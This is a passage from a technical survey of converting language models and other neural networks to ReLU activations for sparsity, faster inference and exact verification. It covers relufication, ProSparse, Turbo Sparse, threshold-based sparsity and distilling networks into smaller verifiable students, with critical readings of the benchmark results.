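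Over longer training, the activation function does shape the pre-activations. In the preprint's appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues compare 1.3-billion-parameter models they trained from scratch with different activation functions. The pre-activation distributions were the same at the start and slowly diverged. The closer the function was to ReLU, the more tightly the pre-activations clustered around zero. A converted model therefore differs from one trained with ReLU from the start, even when the two have similar accuracy.

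Because many of Llama's pre-activations lie just above zero, Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried a *shifted ReLU*:

f(z) = ReLU(z − b), with b = 1

On Llama's distribution, shifting the ReLU by 1 sets about 95% of the outputs to zero at first. The shifted version approximates SiLU much less closely than plain ReLU does. At z = 3, SiLU gives 2.86, plain ReLU gives 3 and the shifted version gives 2. For large z, the shifted version's error approaches 1, while plain ReLU's approaches 0. Even so, the model's accuracy caught up with that of the plain ReLU version within 15 billion tokens.

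The extra zeros were less stable. The preprint reported up to 90% sparsity at similar accuracy, but while preparing the published version, Mirzadeh and colleagues found an error in the code that calculated sparsity. After the correction, sparsity starts high but falls quickly during fine-tuning. Training evidently moved many pre-activations back above the new threshold, so the stability they saw with plain ReLU does not extend to every change of activation.

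A shifted ReLU, ReLU(w·x + c − 1), is an ordinary ReLU neuron with its bias lowered by 1, so the shift doesn't affect whether exact verification is possible. It only changes where training starts. ReluLLaMA, ProSparse and TurboSparse are later conversions of gated models, and the last two add measures to raise sparsity.

### What a fair comparison needs

The one-point or two-point gaps compare a converted model with the original, but the converted model has also read 30 billion more tokens, from a different mixture of text. Its score can change for either reason:

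converted − original = (converted − control) + (control − original)

The *control* is a copy of the original model that keeps its old activation and receives the same extra training. The first bracket is the effect of ReLU and the second is the effect of the training. Llama's average fell by 1.3 points in stage one. ReLU itself would have lowered the average by only 0.3 points if the control had also lost a point, but by 2.3 if the control had gained one.

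Further training on new data may shift scores on single tasks by several points. In *SGA-Sparse*, Yin and Li (2026) trained Llama models that keep SiLU but use only the neurons with the largest gate outputs for each token. After training on 30 billion tokens of web text, their 1-billion-parameter model used only a quarter of its feed-forward neurons at a time, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 60.4% to 67.4%. The new training data probably caused this rise, since switching off three quarters of the neurons is unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of science. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the same model fell from 63.6% to 59.0%. These changes of 5 to 7 points on single tasks are several times larger than the gaps that relufication left in the averages.

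Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap they report may come from fine-tuning rather than ReLU. They expect more training to narrow it further, which is plausible but untested beyond 50 billion tokens. In their closest approach to a matched control, they fine-tuned each model with three activation functions and compared the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They gave the models five worked examples per question.

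| Activation during fine-tuning | Falcon 7B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| GELU | 27.7% | 35.9% |
| ReLU | 27.9% | 34.7% |

Falcon's scores are of little use here because they are close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Llama's are more useful. The ReLU version scored 0.4 points below the version that kept SiLU, which suggests that ReLU itself does little harm. But switching to GELU raised the score by 0.8 points, and there is no obvious reason it should improve a model built around SiLU, so differences of about a point may be noise. The humanities score also fell by 3.1 points, from 37.9% to 34.8%, which a gain in science and technology partly offset in the overall score.

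Mirzadeh and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT, Falcon and Llama with each of the three functions, and within each model the three versions had about the same average accuracy on the zero-shot tasks. This is better evidence than the comparison with the originals, and it shows that models can also be converted from ReLU to a smooth function. However, each version was run only once, so readers cannot tell a real half-point loss from chance. The conversions of small image networks by Shvetsov and colleagues have a similar weakness, because the GELU baselines did not get the extra epoch of training.

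A good test would fine-tune the same model several times with the old activation and several times with ReLU, using the same data, learning rate and number of tokens, and compare the two groups. This would take little compute compared with pretraining. For verification, the result matters mainly when deciding whether to convert at all, because better data could avoid a loss caused by poor fine-tuning data, whereas a loss caused by ReLU would have to be accepted to be able to prove properties of the model.

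### Switching during pretraining

Lomeli and colleagues avoided the problem of extra training by switching to ReLU during pretraining. They trained all models of a given size on the same number of tokens, 47 billion for the 1.5-billion-parameter models and 80 billion for the 3-billion-parameter ones. The switched models used ReLU for the final 5% to 20% of the steps. A model trained with SiLU throughout serves as a matched control, and comparison with a model trained with ReLU throughout shows whether starting with a smooth function helped.

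They kept the optimiser's state at the switch and did not warm the learning rate up again. The loss jumped immediately, then fell quickly. The normal schedule had already reduced the learning rate to about a sixtieth of its peak with 5% of the steps left, or a twenty-ninth with 10% left. Pretraining was in effect already using a fine-tuning learning rate, and the change of activation did not destabilise it.

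The simplest version used SiLU for most of the run and then switched to ReLU. It gave 80% zeros, but the model was no better than one trained with ReLU throughout. Lomeli and colleagues conclude that a late switch alone is not enough.

Preparing the model for the switch with *stochastic activations*, which choose randomly between SiLU and ReLU on negative inputs, did work. If the probability p of choosing SiLU is 0.3, for example, the model applies ReLU to 70% of its negative inputs, so the later layers learn to work with zeros. On the other 30%, SiLU's nonzero slope lets neurons with negative pre-activations keep learning. The version in the table below uses SiLU on positive inputs, then switches to ReLU on all inputs for the last 5% of training.

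| Training | Loss, 1.5B | Loss, 3B | Benchmarks, 1.5B | Benchmarks, 3B | Zeros, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU throughout | 2.122 | 1.974 | 45.4 | 51.5 | 0% |
| ReLU throughout | 2.161 | 2.043 | 44.1 | 48.6 | 95% |
| Stochastic (p = 0.3), then ReLU | 2.138 | 1.992 | 45.1 | 50.9 | 88% |

Losses are measured on held-out text, and benchmark figures are averages over twelve tasks, including two on writing code. Preparation plus a switch removed about three fifths of the loss gap between ReLU and SiLU in the smaller model and about three quarters in the larger one. Its benchmark averages were clearly above those from training with ReLU from the start, but 0.3 and 0.6 points below SiLU's. Lomeli and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as on par with SiLU or slightly better.

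The final ReLU phase is essential. With p = 0.5, the smaller model's loss was 2.530 after the swap alone, but 2.144 when the last 5% of training used ReLU. Using 10% gave almost the same result (2.145), and 20% was slightly worse (2.155). For this model, 5% is a little over 2 billion tokens, far fewer than the 30 billion that Mirzadeh and colleagues used. A model that has already trained with ReLU probably needs less fine-tuning after the swap.

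Part of the advantage over ReLU comes from avoiding *dead neurons*, which no longer respond to any input. In the model trained with ReLU throughout, a large fraction of the gate neurons had weights close to zero, less than a thousandth of the average size. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every token receives no gradient, so it can never recover. These dead neurons disappeared when pretraining used SiLU. This helps accuracy but removes a benefit for verification, since a neuron that never responds to its input is stable on every input region.

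Researchers disagree about how much a smooth function helps during pretraining. Lomeli and colleagues found a benchmark advantage for SiLU of 1.3 points in the smaller model and 2.9 in the larger. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that all the functions they tried performed very similarly. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens and got the same final loss with SiLU and ReLU, but slightly higher task accuracy with SiLU. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the number of dead neurons, which could depend on each group's training details.

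Based on these results, anyone about to pretrain a model that they will later want to verify could reasonably use either ReLU throughout or stochastic activations followed by ReLU. Pretraining with SiLU and switching at the end gains nothing over using ReLU throughout. This is not an argument against converting an existing SiLU model, because training a ReLU model from scratch would take far more compute. Lomeli and colleagues trained all these models from scratch, so their experiments do not show whether a period of stochastic training would help an existing SiLU model before the final switch.

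### Newer models

In November 2026, Yin and Li used relufication as a baseline in experiments on Llama 3.2. They trained the converted models on 20 billion tokens. Average accuracy over eight tasks fell from 54.9% to 51.3% in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 62.6% to 59.8% in the 3-billion-parameter model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose on Wikipedia text from 9.7 to 18.8 in the smaller model and from 7.8 to 10.2 in the larger.

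These losses of 3.6 and 2.8 points are larger than those Mirzadeh and colleagues found, but they probably overstate the loss from plain conversion. To compare methods at equal sparsity, Yin and Li kept only the top 15% of neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. If the converted models resembled Llama 7B, which had 38% of its neurons active after stage one, this rule would have switched off more than half of the neurons that ReLU left on. The training was also a third shorter.

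Yin and Li's own method scored 53.9% and 60.8% with the same sparsity and number of tokens, beating relufication at both model sizes while keeping SiLU. If selecting the strongest neurons gives as much sparsity with less damage, people who only want speed have less reason to convert to ReLU. However, such a model still cannot be verified exactly, because the neurons that remain active have curved activations. Yin and Li also applied their method to Qwen-3.5-4B, a 2026 model, but did not apply relufication to it.

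### What the benchmarks leave out

The conversions of Falcon and Llama all began with base models, which have learned to continue text but not to act as assistants. To make an assistant, developers usually train a base model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Mirzadeh and colleagues, Lomeli and colleagues, and Yin and Li report no measurements of instruction following, refusals or calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) after conversion.

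All three could suffer. The recipe trains on tens of billions of tokens of ordinary web text, which contains few examples of an assistant declining a request, so it could weaken behaviours learned in a much shorter stage of training. An engineer could convert the base model and then repeat the assistant training, but would have to test the new assistant's behaviour from the beginning. Calibration could suffer even if accuracy does not, because the probabilities can shift while the most likely answer stays the same.

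Equal accuracy is also weak evidence that two models behave alike. If the original and converted models each answer 68% of the questions correctly, they could be right on the same questions, or they could both be right on as few as 36%, with each alone being right on another 32%. A more direct measure would be how often the two models give the same answer, or how far apart their next-token probabilities are, on the kind of input that the proof will cover.

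## Raising sparsity with penalties, thresholds and double ReLU gates

After a Llama model is switched to ReLU and fine-tuned, about a third of its gate outputs are still above zero, and these take computing time. To get more zeros, engineers have added a penalty for active neurons to the training loss, raised the threshold below which a neuron outputs zero, and applied a second ReLU to the up-projection. In the resulting models, about 90% of activations are zero. Several of these models score higher than the originals, although most of that gain probably comes from the extra training data.

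### Why the plain swap stops at two thirds

THUNLP, a Tsinghua University research group, and ModelBest, a Chinese AI company, made *ReluLLaMA-7B* as a plain conversion of Llama 2 7B. They replaced the SiLU in each gate with ReLU and trained the model on about 5 billion tokens from Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and the Pile, a large mixed text collection. Because this is little data, they added a distillation term to the loss, which pulls the model's next-token probabilities towards the original's. In their own tests, the average over six benchmarks fell from 51.0% to 48.0%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 14.5% to 10.6%.

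About 67% of ReluLLaMA's feed-forward activations are zero. The up-projection value that multiplies each gate output is almost never exactly zero, so in practice a neuron outputs zero only when its gate's pre-activation is negative or zero. The ordinary training loss does not reward zeros, and as in the earlier conversions, fine-tuning hardly changes how often they occur. Longer training does not help. In *ProSparse*, Song, Han and colleagues (2024) trained their own plain ReLU version of LLaMA2-7B and measured 66% zeros after 35 billion tokens and 65% after 89 billion.

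Song, Han and colleagues also tried the shifted ReLU, with its shift b tuned to 0.1 for the best scores. It gave only 70% zeros after 35 billion tokens and 68% after 89 billion. They say they could not replicate the nearly 95% sparsity that Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed. The error that Mirzadeh and colleagues later found in their own sparsity code probably explains much of the disagreement. The two groups also used different shifts (0.1 against 1). The failed replication was on Llama, so it does not cast doubt on the 94% zeros in Falcon.

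### ProSparse: a penalty that rises in stages

ProSparse has three steps. The first is the plain swap, followed in the 7-billion-parameter model by about 10 billion tokens of ordinary training.

The second step adds an *L1 penalty*, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the neurons' outputs. If m is the list of products in one layer,

m = ReLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux

then the model trains on

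loss = language-modelling loss + λ · Σ ‖m‖₁

where the sum runs over all layers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For one active neuron with gate pre-activation g and up-projection value u, the penalty is λ·g·|u|, and its derivative with respect to g is λ|u|. This push towards zero does not weaken as g gets small. A squared penalty, λg²u², would have the derivative 2λgu², which fades as g approaches zero and so tends to leave many small positive outputs. With the L1 penalty, g keeps falling unless the neuron is useful enough for prediction to outweigh the push. Once g is negative, the neuron outputs zero and the penalty no longer acts on it.

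A strong penalty from the start would disturb the model too abruptly, so Song, Han and colleagues raise λ in stages. In a stage that begins at step T₀ with strength λ₀ and ends at step T₁ with strength λ₁, the value at step t is

λ(t) = λ₀ + (λ₁ − λ₀) · ½[1 + sin(π(t − T₀)/(T₁ − T₀) − π/2)]

This curve is flat at both ends and steepest in the middle, which gives the weights time to adapt around each change. The 7-billion-parameter model followed this schedule:

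| Steps | λ | Tokens so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5,000 | 0 | 10.5 billion |
| 5,000–6,000 | 0.005 | 12.6 billion |
| 6,000–10,000 | rises to 0.05 | 21.0 billion |
| 10,000–12,000 | 0.05 | 25.2 billion |
| 12,000–16,000 | rises to 0.2 | 33.6 billion |
| 16,000–16,500 | 0.2 | 34.6 billion |

At step 7,000, a quarter of the way through the first rise, λ is only 0.012. At step 8,000 it is 0.0275, exactly halfway.

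The gradual rise seems to help. With a constant λ of 0.1 after the swap and the same number of tokens, the model reached 88.6% zeros and averaged 36.3% on the benchmarks, while the staged version reached 89.3% zeros and averaged 38.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the staged version scored 2.1 points higher at almost equal sparsity.

The final share of zeros depends mainly on the last value of λ. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Song, Han and colleagues fitted

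zeros (%) = 100 − exp(3.49 − 1.76 · λ^0.30)

for values of λ from about 0.01 upwards. The formula gives 79% at λ = 0.01 and 89% at λ = 0.2, so the last ten points of sparsity take a penalty twenty times as strong.

The third step replaces ReLU with *FATReLU*, a function that Kurtz and colleagues introduced in 2020:

f(z) = z if z ≥ t, and 0 if z < t

The shifted ReLU subtracts b from every value it doesn't set to zero, while FATReLU leaves those values unchanged. With t = 0.01, FATReLU raised the share of zeros from 88.1% to 89.3% and the average score from 38.3% to 38.5%, though the score difference is small enough to be noise. At t = 0.03, the model had 91.0% zeros and scored 38.1%. FATReLU is discontinuous at t, which complicates exact verification, so someone who wants proofs could skip it and lose about one percentage point of zeros.

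The penalty also makes sparsity depend more on the input. In ReluLLaMA, 66% to 68% of activations are zero on every dataset that Song, Han and colleagues checked. In ProSparse-7B, 84% are zero on Wikipedia and 98% on a set of multiple-choice questions from its training data. The headline figure of 89% therefore depends on the mixture of text used to measure it.

### What the ProSparse average hides

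Song, Han and colleagues compared the converted models on seven groups of tests.

| Test group | LLaMA2-7B | ReluLLaMA-7B | ProSparse-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 16.37 | 15.85 | 19.42 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 69.59 | 69.64 | 66.27 |
| Reading comprehension | 61.87 | 70.54 | 63.50 |
| GSM8K | 12.96 | 5.84 | 12.13 |
| MMLU | 44.45 | 38.64 | 45.48 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32.96 | 35.07 | 34.99 |
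| AGIEval | 27.53 | 27.73 | 27.46 |
| **Average** | **37.96** | **37.62** | **38.46** |

ReluLLaMA's average fell by only 0.3 points, although it lost more than half of its GSM8K score and nearly 6 points on MMLU. A large gain in reading comprehension offset these losses. All of that gain came from TyDi QA, a multilingual question set, where the score rose from 36.8% to 63.2%.

ProSparse's average has the same weakness. Its TyDi QA score rose from 36.8% to 59.8%, which alone adds 1.1 points to the overall average. The average rose by only 0.5 points, so without the TyDi QA gain it would have fallen by 0.6. BoolQ fell from 76.0% to 62.5%, and HellaSwag fell by 4.6 points. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest that the extra training changed how the model handles particular question formats, as well as what it can do.

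The larger ProSparse model improved from 44.06% to 44.90% with 88.8% zeros, mostly because of better scores on code and GSM8K. MiniCPM-1B, a small model for phones and similar devices, went from 44.44% to 44.72% with 87.9% zeros. Its conversion also included an instruction-tuning stage, in which the penalty had to stay on to keep sparsity from dropping. A penalty of 0.01 worked better there than the 0.05 used before that stage.

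Changing the activation is unlikely to have produced these gains. Besides code, Wikipedia and the Pile, the training data contained large instruction collections such as UltraChat, Flan and P3, which teach a model to answer questions in set formats. The original LLaMA2 is a base model that was not trained on such collections. Song, Han and colleagues also say they chose the training settings to "just match" the original models' benchmark scores, so the close match is partly a result of that tuning.

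Their appendix contains a more informative comparison, between ProSparse and plain ReLU after equal numbers of training tokens:

| LLaMA2-7B version | Average, 34.6B tokens | Zeros | Average, 89.1B tokens | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | 41.40 | 66% | 41.52 | 65% |
| Shifted ReLU | 41.33 | 70% | 41.40 | 68% |
| ProSparse | 38.46 | 89% | 40.67 | 88% |

Plain ReLU beat the original SiLU model by 3.4 points. The activation change is very unlikely to have improved the model that much, so nearly all of the gain must come from the new data. A comparison with ReluLLaMA supports this. It uses the same activation and started from the same model, but scored 3.8 points lower after training on different data with a seventh of the tokens.

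ProSparse's gain of 0.5 points over the original therefore breaks down as

38.46 − 37.96 = (38.46 − 41.40) + (41.40 − 37.96) = −2.94 + 3.44

The first bracket is the drop in performance from the extra zeros. It shrinks to 0.85 points with 89 billion tokens, which let Song, Han and colleagues raise the penalty more slowly. They call the performance "comparable", which is fair for the longer run but generous for the shorter one. They trained each model only once.

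For someone who wants to verify the model, this table favors stopping at plain ReLU, which has the highest average at both lengths and is piecewise linear at the same points in the network. The penalty would be worth the lower average if the extra zeros made neurons stable over whole input regions, but Song, Han and colleagues measured zeros only on ordinary inputs.

### Turbo Sparse: a second ReLU

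Song, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Turbo Sparse*, looked for more zeros in the up-projection. They compared ReluLLaMA with the original Llama 2 and found that conversion had changed the distribution of the gate's outputs but not that of the up-projection's values, many of which are negative. Their *dReLU* applies ReLU to both:

m = ReLU(Gx) ⊙ ReLU(Ux)

A neuron is now active only if its gate and its up-projection are both positive. If a third of the gates and half of the up-projections were independently positive, one neuron in six would be active, giving 83% zeros. Training on this architecture brought the share of zeros to about 90%.

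The second ReLU is a bigger change than the first. SiLU never outputs less than −0.28, so replacing it with ReLU removes only small negative numbers, but the second ReLU can remove large negative values from the up-projection. For g = 3 and u = −4, a gated layer with one ReLU gives −12 and dReLU gives 0. The second ReLU also gives a verifier another ReLU to split in each neuron, and it doesn't remove the multiplication, which is hard to verify.

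A small experiment suggests that networks can learn to work without these negative values. Song, Xie and colleagues trained two 300-million-parameter models from scratch on 5 billion tokens, one with dReLU and one with the usual SiLU gate. The dReLU model had a slightly higher training loss (3.154 against 3.146), but the two were almost equal in perplexity on Wikipedia text (28.45 against 28.48) and average task accuracy (42.2% for both). When they kept only the largest 10% of the neurons' outputs, perplexity rose to 29.2 with dReLU and 112.4 with SiLU. The comparison is well matched, but the models were very small and trained only briefly, and neither was converted from a pretrained network.

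Song, Xie and colleagues converted Mistral-7B and Mixtral-47B. Mixtral is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which splits each feed-forward layer into eight networks and runs two of them for each token. They trained both models on 150 billion tokens, about three quarters of them web text and the rest mostly academic papers, books, code and mathematics. They then fine-tuned the models on instruction data, including maths word problems.

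| Test | Mistral-7B | TurboSparse-Mistral | Mixtral-47B | TurboSparse-Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 61.43 | 62.20 | 68.09 | 67.49 |
| HellaSwag | 83.32 | 82.17 | 86.62 | 85.22 |
| MMLU | 62.65 | 63.89 | 70.53 | 70.48 |
| TruthfulQA | 44.06 | 46.64 | 48.59 | 56.64 |
| WinoGrande | 79.24 | 76.16 | 83.35 | 82.24 |
| GSM8K | 40.17 | 50.84 | 58.91 | 68.50 |
| **Average as printed** | **61.57** | **63.65** | **69.34** | **71.76** |

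In TurboSparse-Mistral, 90% of the feed-forward neurons are zero. In TurboSparse-Mixtral, 85% of the neurons are zero in each expert that runs, so only about 4% of all the feed-forward neurons are active for a given token.

The rise in Mistral's average comes almost entirely from GSM8K; on the other five tests, the average went from 66.1% to 66.2%. (The six scores for the original model average 61.81, not the printed 61.57, so the gain is 1.8 points instead of 2.1.) GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and the instruction data included a collection of such problems. Instruction data may also explain the better scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Without these two tests, Mistral's average falls by 0.6 points and Mixtral's by 0.8.

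The 3-point loss on WinoGrande is harder to attribute. It could come from dReLU or from training on different text than Mistral used. Song, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that training on 150 billion tokens leaves "some deficiencies" in the models' abilities compared with full pretraining, and they expect more training to reduce them.

### The missing control

Neither ProSparse nor Turbo Sparse trained a matched control that kept its SiLU gates. For ProSparse, the control would be LLaMA2-7B trained on the same 34.6 billion tokens. Comparing it with the plain ReLU version would separate the effect of the data from the effect of ReLU in the 3.4-point gain. For Turbo Sparse, the control would need the same 150 billion tokens and the same instruction tuning, because the maths problems probably had their effect during that tuning.

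The researchers would also need to report each test separately, since one dataset can outweigh all the others in an average. Compute is the obvious obstacle. Song, Han and colleagues needed about ten days on eight A100 GPUs for each 7-billion-parameter model, so a single control would have taken roughly ten more days. That seems a reasonable addition, given that they trained several versions.

Until someone runs such a control, the results support only the narrower claim that a converted model with about 90% zeros can match the original's benchmark average if it is trained on tens or hundreds of billions of tokens of good data. Whether the original would have improved more with the same data is unknown, though the ProSparse appendix makes it look likely.

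Better-controlled comparisons exist for models trained from scratch. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin and colleagues trained gated ReLU models with and without a mild L1 penalty, on the same data with the same settings. At 2 billion parameters, the model scored 48.8% with the penalty and 49.1% without it; at 1 billion, the scores were 44.7% and 44.6%. More than 99% of the penalised models' activations were zero. A penalty can therefore barely affect scores if it is present from the start of training. Cetin and colleagues leave the conversion of existing models to future work.

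### Faster inference and the network that runs

The extra zeros make models faster. Song, Han and colleagues ran ProSparse-7B in PowerInfer, a program built for sparse models, and it generated text 4.4 times as fast as the original model did in ordinary software. ReluLLaMA was 3.1 times as fast.

PowerInfer gets much of this speed by using a small predictor to estimate which neurons will be zero and skipping them without checking. For ProSparse-7B, the predictors found 93% of the active neurons, and the rest were wrongly skipped. The network that runs therefore differs slightly from the converted ReLU network, and a proof about the ReLU network would not cover it. Song, Han and colleagues also wrote GPU routines that compute every gate first and skip only true zeros. These routines preserve the network's function, apart from rounding, but are slower than PowerInfer. They made one of the layer's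 three matrix multiplications 1.9 times as fast and another 1.5 times as fast.

### Sparsity without a new activation

Since 2025, much of the work on sparsity has kept the smooth activation and skipped neurons whose outputs are small. One motive is to avoid the extensive training that conversion needs, which *R-Sparse* (2025) describes as a significant overhead that limits who can use conversion.

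Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how many activations can be set to zero, without any training, before a model's performance suffers. They kept just enough of the largest entries in each activation vector to make up a chosen share of its total absolute value, and set the rest to zero. They define *critical sparsity* as the highest share of zeros at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original performance. Critical sparsity tended to rise with model size in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, but varied a lot between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens, it ranged from 51% on WinoGrande to 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge.

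*Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) used low-precision copies of G and U to estimate each neuron's output, then computed only the neurons with large estimates, using the original weights and SiLU. Without retraining, Llama-3 8B kept its average of 70.1% over six tasks when half of the feed-forward computation was skipped. Skipping 70% reduced the average to 63.4%, and reduced Qwen3.5 9B's from 70.9% to 63.0%. Conversion still allows more zeros, but many users may prefer a smaller saving that needs no training. Szatkowski and colleagues point out that other techniques can speed up generation by up to four times without changing the output, which further weakens the case for converting a model only for speed.

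A verifier gains nothing from this kind of sparsity. Suppose a method sets a SiLU output to zero whenever its absolute value is below 0.1. As a function of the pre-activation z, the neuron's output is then

- zero for z below about −3.54
- curved between −3.54 and −0.23
- zero between −0.23 and 0.18
- curved above 0.18

The original SiLU was one smooth curve, but the new function has two curved pieces and three jumps, so a verifier has to split cases at the jumps and still bound the curves between straight lines. If it can prove that a neuron stays in one of the zero intervals over the whole input region, it can delete that neuron, but the neurons that most affect the output remain curved. Prox would be even harder to verify, because the verifier would also have to model the low-precision copies used to decide which neurons to skip.

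Trainable thresholds do not solve the problem either. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, place the function

f(x) = sign(x) · ReLU(|x| − Δ)

before every matrix multiplication and learn a separate Δ for each one. In a model designed for low-power chips, this removed up to 76% of the multiply-and-add operations with little loss in performance. The function is continuous and consists of three straight pieces, so an exact verifier could handle it as the difference of two ReLUs, ReLU(x − Δ) − ReLU(−x − Δ). But Richter and colleagues add it to the model's existing functions instead of replacing them, so it creates new cases to split without removing any curves.

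## Distilling a network into a smaller ReLU network

Fine-tuning after a swap keeps the original network's layers and size, which may be far too large for an exact verifier. Distillation removes that limit by training a newly designed ReLU network, the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of the original, the *teacher*. In most published experiments that verified the student, the teacher already used ReLU. The gains in those experiments came from making the student smaller or less steep, or from training losses that reward provability, so they are only indirect evidence about replacing a smooth activation.

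### How to train a student

The engineer first chooses an architecture that the verifier supports. For example, if the verifier only handles fully connected layers, the student cannot contain convolutions.

The engineer next chooses the training inputs. The teacher supplies a target output for any input, so the engineer needs neither the original training data nor human labels. If the engineer already knows which input region the proof will cover, they can draw extra training inputs from it.

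Training then pulls the student's outputs towards the teacher's. If the outputs are quantities such as steering angles, the usual loss is the mean squared difference over M inputs:

loss = (1/M) · Σₖ ‖s(xₖ) − t(xₖ)‖²

Here s is the student and t the teacher. A classifier instead gives each class i a score tᵢ, which the softmax function turns into a probability. Dividing the scores by a *temperature* T first makes the probabilities more even:

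pᵢ = exp(tᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ/T)

Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at T = 1, but 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6% at T = 4. The softened version puts more weight on how the teacher ranks the wrong classes, which a plain label doesn't show. If qᵢ is the student's probability at the same temperature and y is the correct label, the standard loss, in the form used by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, is

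loss = (1 − α) · CE(s(x), y) + α · T² · Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the label, and α sets the balance between the label and the teacher. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

The factor T² compensates for the gradient weakening as T grows. The derivative of the KL term with respect to the student's score sᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2024) shows that for a large T and scores centred on zero, this is close to (sᵢ − tᵢ)/(N·T²), where N is the number of classes. At high temperatures, matching probabilities is therefore almost the same as minimising the squared error between raw scores.

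Training stops when the average difference between student and teacher on held-out inputs falls below a chosen threshold or the time budget runs out. Even if the average difference is small, the difference can still be large at some points in the input region.

### What the student inherits

A swapped network starts with the original weights, so it probably keeps much of the original's behaviour even on inputs that the fine-tuning data does not cover. A student with random initial weights learns only from the teacher's behaviour on the training inputs, so the two networks can differ by any amount on other inputs.

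Distilling into a new network lets the engineer leave out anything that is hard to verify, including convolutions, skip connections and the products in gated layers. It requires a full training run, which is practical for a controller or a small image classifier but probably explains why the conversions of Llama and Mistral kept the old weights. ReluLLaMA combined fine-tuning with distillation by adding a distillation term to its training loss.

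### Smaller students of two driving networks

Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, built a tool called R4V that derives a student's architecture from the teacher's and then distils. It has three main operations:

- *Drop* deletes layers.
- *Scale* multiplies the number of neurons in a layer, or the height and width of the input image, by a chosen factor.
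- *Linearize* removes the skip connection from a residual block, which leaves a plain chain of layers. Despite its name, it does not remove the activation functions.

Shriver and colleagues tested R4V on DAVE-2, which steers a car from camera images, and DroNet, which predicts a steering angle and a probability of collision for a drone. DAVE-2 has 82,669 neurons in 13 layers, and DroNet has more than 475,000. The students trained for 50 epochs for DAVE-2 and 100 for DroNet, which took about 11 hours on average. They kept the version of each student from the epoch with the lowest validation error.

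The experiments used 10 properties for DAVE-2 and 20 for DroNet. Each property allowed every pixel of a test image to change by at most 2. Depending on the property, the steering angle had to stay within 10 degrees of a target or the collision prediction had to stay the same. The verifiers had 24 hours per property.

| Network and verifier | Original | Student |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, Reluplex | Unsupported layers | 10 proved, under a minute each |
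| DroNet, ERAN | Unsupported layers | 8 "true", 12 "false", about 10 minutes each |
| DAVE-2, Neurify | 10 unknown, 20,318 seconds on average | 10 proved, 2,449 seconds on average |
| DroNet, Planet | 20 out of time or memory | 1 proved, 2 refuted, 17 out of time or memory |

Removing unsupported layers made Reluplex and ERAN usable, but the results are weaker than they appear. For Reluplex, Shriver and colleagues removed all five convolutional layers from DAVE-2, and the student's mean squared error relative to the teacher was 0.062. Another student with 11 neurons had the same error, so both had probably learned little more than a typical steering angle, and a network that almost ignores its input is easy to prove robust. The DroNet student had a steering error of 0.020 and 97.9% accuracy on collisions. ERAN encloses the possible outputs in a larger set, so some of its 12 "false" verdicts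 may be wrong.

The Neurify result is the strongest. On the original DAVE-2, Neurify sometimes crashed and could not settle any property, even after more than five hours on each. Using a student with three fewer convolutional layers and two fewer fully connected layers made Neurify about eight times as fast and let it prove ten properties. Shriver and colleagues do not give the student's error alongside this result.

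DroNet shows the limits of the approach. The distilled network omits most of DroNet's layers and takes a 10 × 10 pixel input instead of 200 × 200, but the verifier Planet still couldn't decide 17 of the 20 properties. It proved one in about 19 minutes and took many hours to refute each of the other two. Shrinking the input also changes the property, which now covers changes to the small image. A proof applies to the original camera image only if resizing cannot turn small pixel changes into larger ones.

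### The range of usable sizes

The student must be large enough to imitate the teacher but small enough to verify in time. Shriver and colleagues call this range of sizes the "complexity sweet spot". For DAVE-2, they required a mean squared error below 0.01 relative to the teacher and an answer to every property within three hours. They tried dropping different numbers of layers to find a student that met both requirements.

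| Layers dropped | Neurons | Error | Result with Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the teacher) | 82,669 | 0 | 10 unknown |
| All but one computing layer | 11 | 0.062 | 10 proved, in seconds |
| 4 convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 proved |
| 4 fully connected | 81,345 | 0.008 | Verifier could not process it |
| 2 convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 timeout |
| 2 fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 proved, just under 3 hours each |

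Three of the 16 students trained in this study met both requirements. The choice of threshold matters a lot. If the angles are in radians, as is usual for this driving dataset, an error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical difference of about 5 degrees between student and teacher. That is about half the 10-degree margin in the properties, and the difference on individual images can be larger.

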